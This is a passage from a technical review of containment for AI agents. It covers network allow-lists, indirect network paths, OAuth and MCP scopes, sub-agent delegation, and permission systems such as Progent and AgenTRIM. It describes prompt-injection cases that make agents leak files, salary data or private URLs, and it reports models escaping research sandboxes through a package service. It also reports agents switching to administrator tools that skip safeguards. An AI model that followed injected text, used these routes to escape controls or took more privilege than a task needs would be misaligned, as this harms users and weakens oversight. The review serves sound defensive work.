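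A company's own services can create the same problem. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine whose allow-list included Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without it. An outside party reported that a file containing hidden instructions could lead Claude to upload other files from the user's folder to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed this because the destination was on the list. Anthropic then added another proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. It now thinks of an allow-list entry as a "capability grant", because the entry makes every function of the permitted service available. OpenAI's rule allowing all of its own subdomains is a broad grant of this kind.

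A proxy can apply finer rules only if it can read the requests. Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, so an ordinary proxy sees the name of the destination but not the contents. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents in which an allowed domain "still gives access to the whole service". Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to use this to reach a host outside the list. The testing system reduces that risk by also checking the server name that a program gives when it opens a TLS connection, and rejecting the connection if that name points to a different host.

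### Indirect network paths

An indirect network path is a route to the internet through a permitted service that has outside access. A package mirror is a common example. An organisation may block its agents from the internet but let them install software from an internal mirror, which fetches packages from public registries when it doesn't already have them. If the mirror has a flaw, or offers more functions than its owner realised, an agent may be able to make it fetch other content from the internet.

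GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that a workload able to take over a destination on its allow-list can reach everything that destination can. People who write these lists usually consider what data might leave through each entry, but they also need to consider what software runs at the destination, who can administer it and where it can connect. After models got out of its research sandboxes through a shared package service, OpenAI similarly concluded in August 2026 that blocking direct internet access was insufficient when workloads could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that led outside.

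An agent can get around network restrictions indirectly without exploiting a flaw. It has to reach its model provider, but the provider may also offer web search or code execution on its own servers, and traffic from those servers never passes through the operator's proxy. The provider may also offer file storage, where one agent can leave material for another. The system in *Who Grades the Agent?* blocks these routes with a relay that by default forwards only requests for the model's output. The relay also adds the provider's credentials itself, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere.

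Even a package service that works as designed can supply more than its users intended. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, describes programming tasks in which the model works on an older version of a public project. The public Go package service can supply later versions of the project, which may already contain the solution, and so can copies of the project under other owners' names. The sandbox therefore has to block the project and its copies by name before applying the general rule that allows Go packages.

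### Reading requests that send data

Fetching a web page can leak data, because the request sends the page's address to the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how a prompt injection can cause a model to request an address that contains private information, such as the user's email address. The site's owner can then read that information in the server's logs. The user may not notice, because loading an image or a link preview is enough to send the request.

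Codex cloud has an option to allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. This blocks ordinary uploads and most changes to other systems, but an agent can still send data in the address of a GET request.

A list of trusted sites also offers limited protection, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses. OpenAI adds that a rigid list produces frequent warnings, which people may get used to clicking through. It therefore lets ChatGPT's agent load a page without asking only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded the page's exact address. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

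The check works because an address built from a user's private data is unlikely to appear in a public index. OpenAI presents it as protection against this one kind of leak. It does not establish that the page is safe to read, and it still produces a warning for a legitimate page that the crawler has not found.

### Shorter lists, narrower requests and a second control

The simplest defence is to allow fewer destinations and to give each kind of agent its own list. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that did this. Its research and development agents could reach only Anthropic's API, GitHub's API and the project-tracking service Linear. Its operations agents had a different list that included Slack and Telegram. The network blocked and logged all other connections, so an agent could not contact an arbitrary mail server, whatever its instructions. However, strangers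 can hold accounts on GitHub and Telegram, so even a three-entry list can include a shared service through which an agent could reach them.

For those services, a proxy that can read the requests can restrict what the agent does there. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* decrypts and checks each request, and can apply different rules to different paths and request types on the same host. Claude Code's web version has a more specialised proxy for Git. For example, it checks that an upload is going only to the branch configured for the session before passing it on. A general inspection proxy has to decrypt the traffic, so it can see any passwords in it. The operator also has to install the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox, so that programs accept that certificate in place of the real server's.

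*Connection Escrow* proposes a way to inspect traffic without decrypting it in a proxy. The operating system's kernel holds each outgoing connection until a separate verifier approves it, and the system reads the data just before the program encrypts it. The connection then stays encrypted from the program to the destination server.

Supporting services also need limits. GitLab recommends restricting a package mirror's outgoing connections to the registries it serves, so that an agent that takes over the mirror can't reach the rest of the internet. The operator should also block functions that package installation doesn't require, such as the mirror's administration pages. A mirror normally handles short connections and small downloads, so long connections, large outgoing transfers or repeated requests for missing packages should trigger an alert. More generally, GitLab advises securing any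 service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were exposed to the public internet.

A second network control protects against failure of the first, provided that the agent cannot change either one and that they do not share a weakness. Two proxies running the same software, for example, could fail together. Anthropic's custom allow-list proxy failed, while established components such as the virtual machine software held up. This favours putting a simple, well-tested firewall behind any custom proxy. The testing system in *Who Grades the Agent?* has such a firewall on the host machine, with rules that stop even a compromised proxy or relay from reaching the host or private networks.

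OpenAI's redesign of its research infrastructure uses the same idea on a larger scale. High-risk workloads run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set across the whole cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits. High-risk workloads get no live internet access, direct or indirect, but can use a cached service where a workflow requires it. OpenAI described much of this as work in progress, so its account is better evidence of what the company had lacked than of how well the new design works.

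Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, can enforce a similar policy. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design that blocks all agent traffic in both directions by default, then lets agents reach only the service that looks up hostnames, a gateway that controls their tools, and a short list of outside hosts, typically the model provider. The sandboxes where agents' code runs usually get no outside access, and exceptions require approval and a proxy that inspects the traffic.

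There is little research on how much any of these measures reduces harm. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, placed only one paper in its category for control of outgoing network traffic. That paper reported fewer successful attacks in simulations, but its method filtered the content of messages between agents, and it did not test lists of destinations. Several more designs have appeared since the review. For now, the main evidence for network denial is how the controls work and incidents where they were missing or too broad.

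### Installing packages under network denial

The main objection to network denial is that it breaks ordinary work. Software projects depend on packages from public registries, and installing a package may require connections to several hosts. OpenAI concedes that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error". In Claude Code's sandbox, tools can fail even when their destinations are on the list. On macOS, for example, Git cannot fetch code over SSH, one of the two usual methods.

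These failures can lead users to grant more access than the task needs. Claude Code's documentation gives excluding a failing command from the sandbox as one remedy, but the command then has the user's full access to files as well as the network. Anthropic suggests adding a single host to the allow-list when that is enough. Good error messages make this easier. Copilot reports each blocked address, with the command that tried to reach it, in the pull request. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* immediately returns a refusal with its reason, so that programs don't hang. It can also log what a proposed rule would block without blocking anything, so an administrator can test a list before enforcing it.

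Another option is a prepared environment, in which someone installs the dependencies before the agent starts work offline. Codex cloud does this by default, and it also removes setup secrets, such as a password for a private registry, before the agent begins. The agent cannot leak those secrets or download anything new, but if it needs another library partway through, it has to stop or ask for access. The environment also becomes outdated unless someone rebuilds it. Preparation does not remove the risk of malicious packages, because installing a package can run its code during setup, before the agent starts, while the internet is open and the secrets are present.

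A private mirror lets an agent install packages while it works without contacting public registries. The organisation can choose which packages to offer and check them first, but somebody has to keep them current and decide on requests for additions. The agent cannot install a package that nobody has added if the mirror holds only stored copies. A mirror that fetches missing packages automatically makes installation easier, but it also gives the agent an indirect network path, so it needs the same monitoring and restrictions as any other shared service.

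Allow-lists need ongoing maintenance too. Large online services often change their IP addresses, so a firewall that recognises only addresses needs regular updates or software that can follow hostnames. *Caging the Agents* reports this problem and the work of managing exceptions when agents temporarily need a new destination during development. *Avalon-M1* can widen a sandbox's access for setup or grading and then change it back while the sandbox is running.

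## Tool scopes, credentials and delegated authority

A sandbox and its proxy can control whether an agent's request leaves the machine. Once the request reaches an outside service, such as an email provider or a code-hosting site, that service controls what happens next, mainly based on the attached credential. The PocketOS agent could delete a storage volume because the hosting provider accepted the token the agent sent. Limiting what an agent can do on an outside service therefore means limiting the credential or what the service lets its holder do.

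### From consent to a call through an MCP server

Suppose a developer asks an agent to list the open bug reports in a project on a code-hosting site. The agent reaches the site through a hosted Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers the site's functions to agents as tools. MCP's *Authorization* specification (28 July 2026) sets the current rules for this connection. The rules build on OAuth, a family of standards that lets people give an application limited access to an account without giving it their password. Each OAuth scope stands for one kind of access, such as reading bug reports.

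1. The agent framework sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it, names the scope it needs and points the framework to the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens.
2. The framework opens the developer's browser at the authorisation server, where the developer sees what the agent wants to do and approves it.
3. The browser brings back a one-time code, which the framework exchanges for an access token. The framework has to prove that it started the process, so that another program can't use an intercepted code. It also has to state which MCP server the token is for.
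4. The framework attaches the token to every call. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server.
5. The MCP server requests the bug reports from the code-hosting site. For this it needs a separate token from the site's own authorisation server, because the specification forbids it to forward the framework's token.
6. The site checks whether the MCP server's token allows reading bug reports in this project, and returns them or refuses.

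Forwarding the token in step 5 would be simpler, but it would make requests harder to trace. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the site's logs might attribute the requests to someone other than the MCP server that sent them. If several services accepted the same token, an attacker who took over one of them could also use the token at the others.

The model doesn't need to see any of these tokens, and a prompt injection could get it to disclose them. For that reason, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from staff at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, rules out giving the model any access to credentials.

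If the developer then asks the agent to comment on one of the reports, the server again refuses the request and names the missing scope, because the token covers only reading. The framework can request the developer's approval for a new token. This is better than requesting every scope at the start. However, the new request should include all the scopes the framework requested before, and the process has no step for giving up the write scope once the agent has posted its comment. The agent can keep writing for as long as the framework can renew the token.

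A less carefully configured server can give the agent far more access. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the framework requests every scope the server lists. The protocol's guidance justifies this by saying that a general-purpose framework can't determine which scopes matter and that the user can decide on the consent page. But users would have to read a long list carefully, and the evidence on approval fatigue gives little reason to expect that they will. The list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic use requires, and the guidance describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

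Many connections don't follow this process. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own machine usually take their credentials from the local environment, where the user or an administrator has put them. In a roadmap updated on 16 November 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledge that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". They plan to release the next specification on 30 March 2027. Organisations can also skip the individual consent page by using a protocol extension, described on the Model Context Protocol blog, that lets administrators grant access to servers centrally. Employees then find the servers connected when they first log in, and the administrator is responsible for choosing narrow access.

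### Whose identity the agent uses

The service also needs to identify the caller. An agent can act as its user, through an account that several programs share, or under its own identity.

| Identity | What an operator can limit | What the service's log shows | What revocation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | Nothing below the user's own rights if the agent borrows a sign-in; an OAuth token can carry less | The user's name, sometimes with the application's | Revoking a token stops that application; disabling the account stops the user too |
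| Shared service account | One set of permissions, wide enough for every program that uses it | The account, but not which agent acted or who asked | Everything that uses the account |
| The agent's own | Permissions for this agent alone | The agent, and the person it acts for if the system passes that on | This agent only |

When an agent acts as its user, the log accurately records the user's name but doesn't show whether the user or the agent acted. WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) points out that a script, an agent and a thief with a stolen session can all leave the same audit trail. WorkOS sells sign-in software, but the point doesn't depend on its product. An investigator who finds that a file was deleted under an employee's name can't tell from the log whether to question the employee or examine the agent.

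Shared accounts are convenient because a team can set up one account and copy its key wherever it is needed. Microsoft warns that secrets shared among agents erase accountability and make revocation "slow and incomplete". An operator who suspects one agent must either leave it running or cut off every agent that shares its key. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an antipattern for agents, partly because they usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

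One proposal is to give each agent exactly one identifier, and credentials that expire and prove that the agent controls that identifier. The identifier also gives an agent inventory something stable to record. Microsoft similarly advises keeping an agent's identity the same while its permissions change. The agent normally has a minimal role, gets more access for a specific task, and returns to the minimal role when the task ends.

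Giving an agent a separate identity can create a new problem if the agent has more access than the people it serves. An HR agent may need to read every personnel file, because any manager might ask about their own staff. If the HR system checks only the agent's permissions, any employee could get information about any colleague by asking the agent. *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* (2026), from Okta, which sells identity software, recommends checking both sets of permissions and returning only what the agent and the person asking may both see. To do this, the HR system has to receive both identities, and many connections don't carry both.

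No finished standard exists for carrying both. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed naming the specific agent on the consent page and in the resulting token, but the draft expired in February 2026. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, had adopted a proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft. The maintainers of MCP are also setting up a group on agent identity, because their current process relies on a person being present to give consent in a browser.

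### The confused deputy

If an employee who can't open a colleague's file gets the HR agent to summarise it, the agent is acting as a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. An outsider can exploit the agent in the same way through prompt injection.

Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant connected to a calendar, an HR system and email. The user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking the assistant to send the user's salary information to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the HR system and the email provider each receive a valid credential. Like the payment service in the invoice case, they can't detect where the request came from.

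In this design, software outside the model gives the assistant access only to what the task needs, which is this week's calendar. A check blocks the salary lookup because the HR system isn't part of the task, and blocks the email because the task includes no permission to send. Nobody has to recognise the line in the invitation as an attack. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes that something can turn "summarise this week's meetings" into exactly the right permissions.

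A check inside the email tool can detect that the recipient is outside the company, but can't determine whether the user wanted the message sent. The email provider can't either, so without more information it must either allow all messages to outside recipients or block them all. The agent framework can track which text led to the request, but a sub-agent might call the email provider by a route that bypasses the framework. Surapani and colleagues therefore want checks both in the framework, where the context is available, and at the service, which every call has to reach.

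Earlier consent can also produce a confused deputy. Some MCP servers connect many agent frameworks to an outside service under a single registration. Once a user has approved that registration, the service may skip its consent page for later requests, even those from a framework the user has never seen. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered framework before contacting the outside service.

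### Why scopes are coarser than tasks

A scope such as `email.send` lets an agent send email, but it doesn't limit the recipients or the contents. `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the task concerns or when the task is over. In the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, the agent needs to write in one comment box, but a scope for commenting would normally cover every issue the account can reach.

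Scopes can grant more access than a task needs because a service's developers define them in advance for all the applications that might use them, without knowing the tasks. Narrower scopes would also give users more to approve. Users may decline a consent page with too many items, and an agent that asks for one small permission at a time will interrupt them constantly. To reduce these requests, the MCP guidance accepts some excess access. When an agent lacks a scope, it recommends that the server also ask for related scopes that are commonly used with it.

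OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension can express finer limits, such as a payment's amount and recipient. But the application and the service have to agree on what the fields mean, and Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to translate a request in ordinary language into those fields. Researchers are trying to derive permissions from the task automatically. Until that works reliably, operators can narrow a coarse scope in other ways.

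Short token lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. If a task takes five minutes and its token lasts an hour, someone who copies the token as the task ends has 55 minutes left to use it, compared with months for a typical fixed key. Kasselman and colleagues present short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. Okta considers revocation still necessary, which seems right for agents, since one can delete a great deal in an hour. Tokens also expire at a set time rather than when the task ends, so a token can remain valid after the task is finished or expire in the middle of it.

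Refresh tokens weaken the protection that expiring access tokens provide. The framework can exchange a refresh token for new access tokens without asking the user again, so someone who steals one may keep access long after the first access token expires. For applications that can't keep a secret, such as many desktop programs, the MCP specification requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token regularly. This makes a stolen copy less useful, but the agent's own access can still continue indefinitely.

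Separate tools for reading and writing help protect against errors and prompt injections while a task is running and its token is still valid. Microsoft recommends different roles or tools for gathering evidence and for fixing what the agent finds, with extra approval for deletion, export and changes to permissions. The two tools also need different credentials. If both use a token that can write, hiding the write tool from the model prevents ordinary mistakes, but any other program that gets hold of the token can still make changes. Surapani and colleagues would also require fresh authorisation for any write after the agent has read untrusted text in the same session. This would have little effect on an agent that only summarises email, but one that answers email all day would need approval for nearly every reply.

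Limits on a tool's arguments bring its permissions closer to what the task requires. An email tool can allow drafts but not sending, or sending only to colleagues. A database tool can return totals while refusing individual records. These checks are ordinary code and don't depend on the model's judgement, but they cover only what their developer could define in advance. For example, a check on the recipient won't catch a message that sends another customer's data to an approved colleague.

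### Labels such as "read-only"

MCP tools can carry labels that describe their effects. `readOnlyHint` means the tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` means its changes may destroy something. If a tool has no labels, frameworks should assume it can make destructive changes and interacts with outside parties. A framework might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before a destructive one.

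The tool's maker writes these labels, and the protocol does not ensure that they are true. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Frameworks should therefore disregard labels from servers they have no reason to trust. The project concedes that most frameworks instead trust any server the user has installed. A false label could then cause a framework to skip the confirmation prompt that might have prevented the deletion.

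A label can also become false without any dishonesty. Surapani and colleagues warn that a tool's behaviour may drift from its description as developers change the code. They recommend approving a specific version of a tool and reviewing the tool again after it changes. Otherwise, an operator who approved a calendar tool in March may by June be running a version that behaves differently.

Enforcement has to come from something the tool's maker doesn't control. If the agent's token for the code-hosting site permits only reading, the site will refuse a write however the tool is labeled. For a tool that works on local files, the sandbox can block writes, provided the tool runs inside it. A service must also check whether the user may write to the specific project, because a token's write scope doesn't establish that. The MCP guidance lists relying on scopes alone as a common mistake. Microsoft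 likewise advises every service to repeat the check on each call instead of trusting the agent that sent it.

Read-only access at the service is available but not widely used. According to the March post, about 17% of users have turned on GitHub's read-only mode. Some of the others presumably need write access, so the figure doesn't measure how many have more access than they need.

### Delegation to sub-agents

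Suppose the developer's agent has permission to read bug reports and comment on them, and it hands 40 reports to a sub-agent to summarise. The sub-agent only needs to read those reports. If it receives a copy of the main agent's token, a prompt injection in any of them could make the sub-agent post comments across the project.

A read-only token prevents that, but the injected text might still end up in the sub-agent's summary, which goes back to an agent with write access. The framework therefore has to treat the summary as untrusted text, just like the bug reports.

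OAuth's token exchange standard lets an agent ask the authorisation server for a different token to give to a sub-agent. Macaroons are tokens to which the holder can add restrictions, such as an expiry time or a single permitted destination, without contacting the issuer. Later holders cannot remove these restrictions. Both methods require the receiving service to interpret the restrictions, and agents from different suppliers have no shared vocabulary for describing a task.

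Current products often omit this narrowing. The MCP specification covers the connection between a framework and a server, but not what one agent passes to another. Surapani and colleagues also examined the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents. They found that when one agent calls another, the call relies on permissions attached to the first agent's role, rather than on a narrower version of what the user delegated. They credited the service with checking every call against Amazon's access rules, so its weakness is in what those rules can express.

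Logs should record each step in the delegation of authority. If an agent comments on a bug report, an investigator would want to identify the developer who asked for the comment, the main agent, the sub-agent, the MCP server and the account used to post it. Microsoft recommends logging the agent's identity, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the time and the person it acted for. A shared reference number connects the entries in different systems. Logging only the model's replies is not enough, because they don't show which calls were sent or what authority those calls used.

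Few organisations appear to have such records. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the identity company Strata, in which 28% of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. The answers are self-reported and Strata sells products in this area, so the figure is only a rough guide.

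The task is harder when the chain crosses company boundaries. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that even a typical MCP deployment may involve several servers and organisations, each with its own rules. Several proposals would have every agent in the chain sign a record of what it passed on. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), an early draft submitted to the IETF in July, combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation over several steps. Signatures can prove which key approved a step, but not that a developer who asked for a summary meant to authorise the comment that a sub-agent posted.

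Revocation also has to apply further down the chain. If the developer cancels the job, the sub-agent's token, any copies of the data it has stored and any pending calls should all stop being usable. Surapani and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They found no mechanism for extending the cancellation to a sub-agent that belongs to another company, so its access would last until its own token expired or someone there removed it.

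## Fitting permissions to the task: methods and measurements

Narrow scopes, short-lived tokens and argument checks protect a user only if they match the task. A person or program therefore has to work out what the task needs, either before the agent starts or while it runs.

According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically give an agent one fixed set of credentials covering every tool its role might need, instead of fitting permissions to each task. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the common agent frameworks it audited let developers choose an agent's tools but don't authorise each call by default. Excess access was also normal before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privilege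 than they needed.

### Moving one meeting

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Tuesday's budget meeting to Thursday afternoon. The agent has an ordinary grant for the user's calendar.

| Permission granted | What the task needs | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Read all events | The budget meeting, and the free times on Thursday afternoon | All other events, including who attends them and why |
| Change all events | A new time for one event | All other events, and the meeting's title, notes and guests |
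| Send invitations to anyone | One update to the meeting's guests | Messages to everyone else |
| Create events | Nothing | The whole permission |
| Delete events | Nothing | The whole permission |

The middle column is harder to fill in than it looks. If the calendar has no function for changing an event's time, the agent must create a new event and delete the old one, so it needs the last two permissions. If the usual room is taken on Thursday, the agent may need to book another, which requires a permission that isn't in the table. The request also doesn't contain the event's identifier, so nobody can write a rule for that one event until the agent has searched the calendar.

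### Progent: rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts a program between the agent and its tools to check each call against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and gives the agent a reason, so it can try something else.

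A language model writes the rules for each task. For the budget meeting, the process could run as follows.

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside text, and writes the first policy. It allows the agent to search Tuesday's and Thursday's events, and to move any event to Thursday afternoon.
2. The agent searches the calendar. Progent finds that the call matches a rule and runs it.
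3. The model looks at the call, without its result, and decides whether the policy may need an update. If so, it reads the result and proposes new rules. Here it would allow the agent to move only the event whose identifier the search returned.
4. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, compares the two policies. It checks whether the new one allows any call that the old one refused.

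Progent automatically applies an update from policy P to P′ only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Any other update goes to an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting such as "refuse all". Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

Suppose the invitation contains a hidden instruction to email the calendar to an outsider. Even if this causes the model to add an email rule, the solver will detect the expansion. But the solver can't determine whether the task requires the new permission. It would also detect an expansion to book another room, which the task might require, so the approver has to distinguish the two. The guarantee also doesn't cover the first policy, which may already have been too broad.

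Organisations and users can add fixed rules that override the model's. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's result could cause an update to loosen the limits. The solver prevents updates from loosening the limits silently, but an inattentive approver could still approve the change.

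### Progent's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, gives an agent everyday tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack messaging, travel booking, and office work with email, calendars and files. In some runs, some of the data the agent's tools return contains an attacker's instructions. Testers measure how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, with and without attacks, and how many attacks succeed.

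Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write its policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. When the first policy was never updated, the rate was 2.5%. The researchers excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because the user had asked it to book a hotel and a permission rule can't distinguish the wrong hotel from the right one.

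On a second benchmark, ASB, which has ten scenarios and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

To imitate a careless user, these tests approved every expansion automatically. Monotonic confinement therefore did not contribute to the 1.0% result, which mainly reflects how well GPT-4o writes policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. But the experiment assumed that the reviewer knows a payment tool needs a limit on recipients and rejects a malicious address. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that real approvers would do worse.

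GPT-4o dates from 2024. Fewer attacks succeed against newer models even without Progent, so it has fewer to prevent. With Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

### MiniScope: choosing among existing scopes

Because a model can write bad permission rules, *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the model's judgement and chooses from permissions that services already define. It arranges tool calls into a hierarchy of permission groups derived from OAuth scopes, in which a broad scope contains narrower ones. It then uses an integer program, an optimisation method for choosing among discrete items, to find the smallest set of permissions that covers the task. The model's judgement still matters because the model proposes the calls that the permissions have to cover.

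The set of scopes with the lowest risk score may not be the only reasonable answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their optimum is unique. For the budget meeting, one scope might allow changes to events in all the user's calendars, while another might cover only the work calendar but also allow changes to who can see it. Either is enough for the task, and neither contains the other. The choice then depends on the risk score someone assigned to each scope, a judgement the hierarchy can't supply. Because MiniScope's groups come from existing scopes, they are also unlikely to isolate a single meeting.

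### AC4A: permissions on dates, files and pages

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resources an agent can reach instead of to its tools. A calendar's developer might divide it into years, months and days, so that access to a month includes its days. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading, writing or creating.

When an agent in AC4A calls a calendar function, the developer's code translates the call into the permissions it requires. A second piece of code subtracts the permissions the user has granted. AC4A allows the call only if none remain, and otherwise it can show the user which are missing.

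To move the budget meeting, the agent would need read and write access to Tuesday and Thursday. That is a small part of the calendar, but it covers every event on both days, and write access in this scheme includes deletion. The permissions also last until someone removes them. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that an agent permitted to change one event could later use that permission to delete another on the same date.

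AC4A lets the user set every permission by hand, so no model decides what the task needs. It can also have a model translate an ordinary sentence into permissions for the user to check. In its "YOLO" mode, the model grants the permissions without asking, which Sharma and Grossman describe as not secure at all.

AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use a web browser. A configuration file links parts of a page to dates or other resources, and AC4A hides the parts the agent may not see. Anything the file doesn't mention stays visible, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default would hide it.

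Mistakes in the developer's code can have the same effect. The paper's sample calendar code determines the action from words in a function's name, such as "create" or "edit", and treats all other functions as reading. If a developer later added a function called "delete_event", an agent with read access could use it.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a game and on a flight booking that involved Outlook, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's events couldn't read July's or add an event in June. Even with permission to book a particular flight, it couldn't read the user's credit card. These demonstrations show that the checks work when the mappings are right, but they don't measure how often the checks stop attacks or prevent the agent from completing its task. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining the mappings the most significant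 practical limitation.

### AgenTRIM: choosing tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that too few permissions make tasks fail, while too many give attackers more to use. Before deployment, AgenTRIM audits the agent's list of tools. While the agent works, AgenTRIM limits access again at every step, so the agent sees a tool only when it needs it. For the budget meeting, it might offer the search tool first and the tool for changing events after the search.

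Some component has to judge which tools each step needs, and an agent that can change events could still change the wrong one.

Shi and colleagues tested a simpler filter on AgentDojo. Before the agent started, a model listed the tools the task would need, and the framework removed the rest. Agents completed fewer tasks with this filter than with Progent, and more attacks succeeded. The filter blocks all legitimate uses of the tools it removes and doesn't restrict the arguments an attacker can pass to the tools it keeps. AgenTRIM re-evaluates which tools to allow at each step, so it may prevent some of the task failures.

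### Elastic least privilege: a price on access

All these designs show the model that it lacks a permission, but not which of its permitted options uses the least access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose showing it a measure of how much access each option uses.

Under elastic least privilege, an agent has a small baseline of access that doesn't draw on its budget. It can use the budget, which refills, to get more access for a short time, within an outer limit set by its owner. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling that forbids certain combinations of access, whatever the budget. A program outside the model issues the credentials and enforces these limits.

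Each extra permission has a weight: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The price per minute is the sum of these weights, multiplied by a factor that rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. Repeated requests raise the price further. The multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the combination that the agent has already acquired. The main forbidden combination has three elements: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for sending data out or changing something. An agent with one of them pays 1.5 times the basic price, and an agent with two pays 3 times. The program refuses the third.

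In a worked example, a coding agent has to fix a failed build in a public project. It already reads public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add a second element and raise the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for six more, and then gives up both. It uses 93 units in total, including a small addition for the second request. If it had asked for both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240.

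In another simulated task, a prompt injection instructs the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The ceiling blocks publication even after the agent's access to the code expires, because the code may still be in its context.

Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and the simulation doesn't test whether a real model would respond to prices. The ceiling doesn't depend on how a model responds, but it does require every credential the agent can use to come from the same program. It could also block ordinary work. A calendar contains private data and invitations from strangers, and moving a meeting changes the calendar, so under a strict reading of the rule, the agent would need the owner's approval to move one.

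Budgets and ceilings cover an agent and its sub-agents, but separately managed agents can also combine their permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can message each other, or write to something that another reads, and reviewing the permissions of linked agents together. The proposal is theoretical, with no supporting measurements.

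### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

Even with well-chosen permissions, an agent often has several permitted ways to do a job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) measures how often agents choose a more powerful tool than necessary.

ToolPrivBench is a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, such as healthcare, education and databases. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three have broader access, make more lasting changes or bypass safeguards. Two models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task, so the agent never needed one of the more powerful three.

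The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a maintenance outage, but a second call succeeds. The powerful tools always work. In one scenario, an agent has to enrol a student in a course. It tries the normal enrolment tool, gets an error, and switches to an administrator's override that skips the university's checks.

Yang and colleagues counted a failure when an agent used a powerful tool within five turns, before trying every ordinary tool. Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed in 64.9%, GPT-5.2 in 9.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in under 10%.

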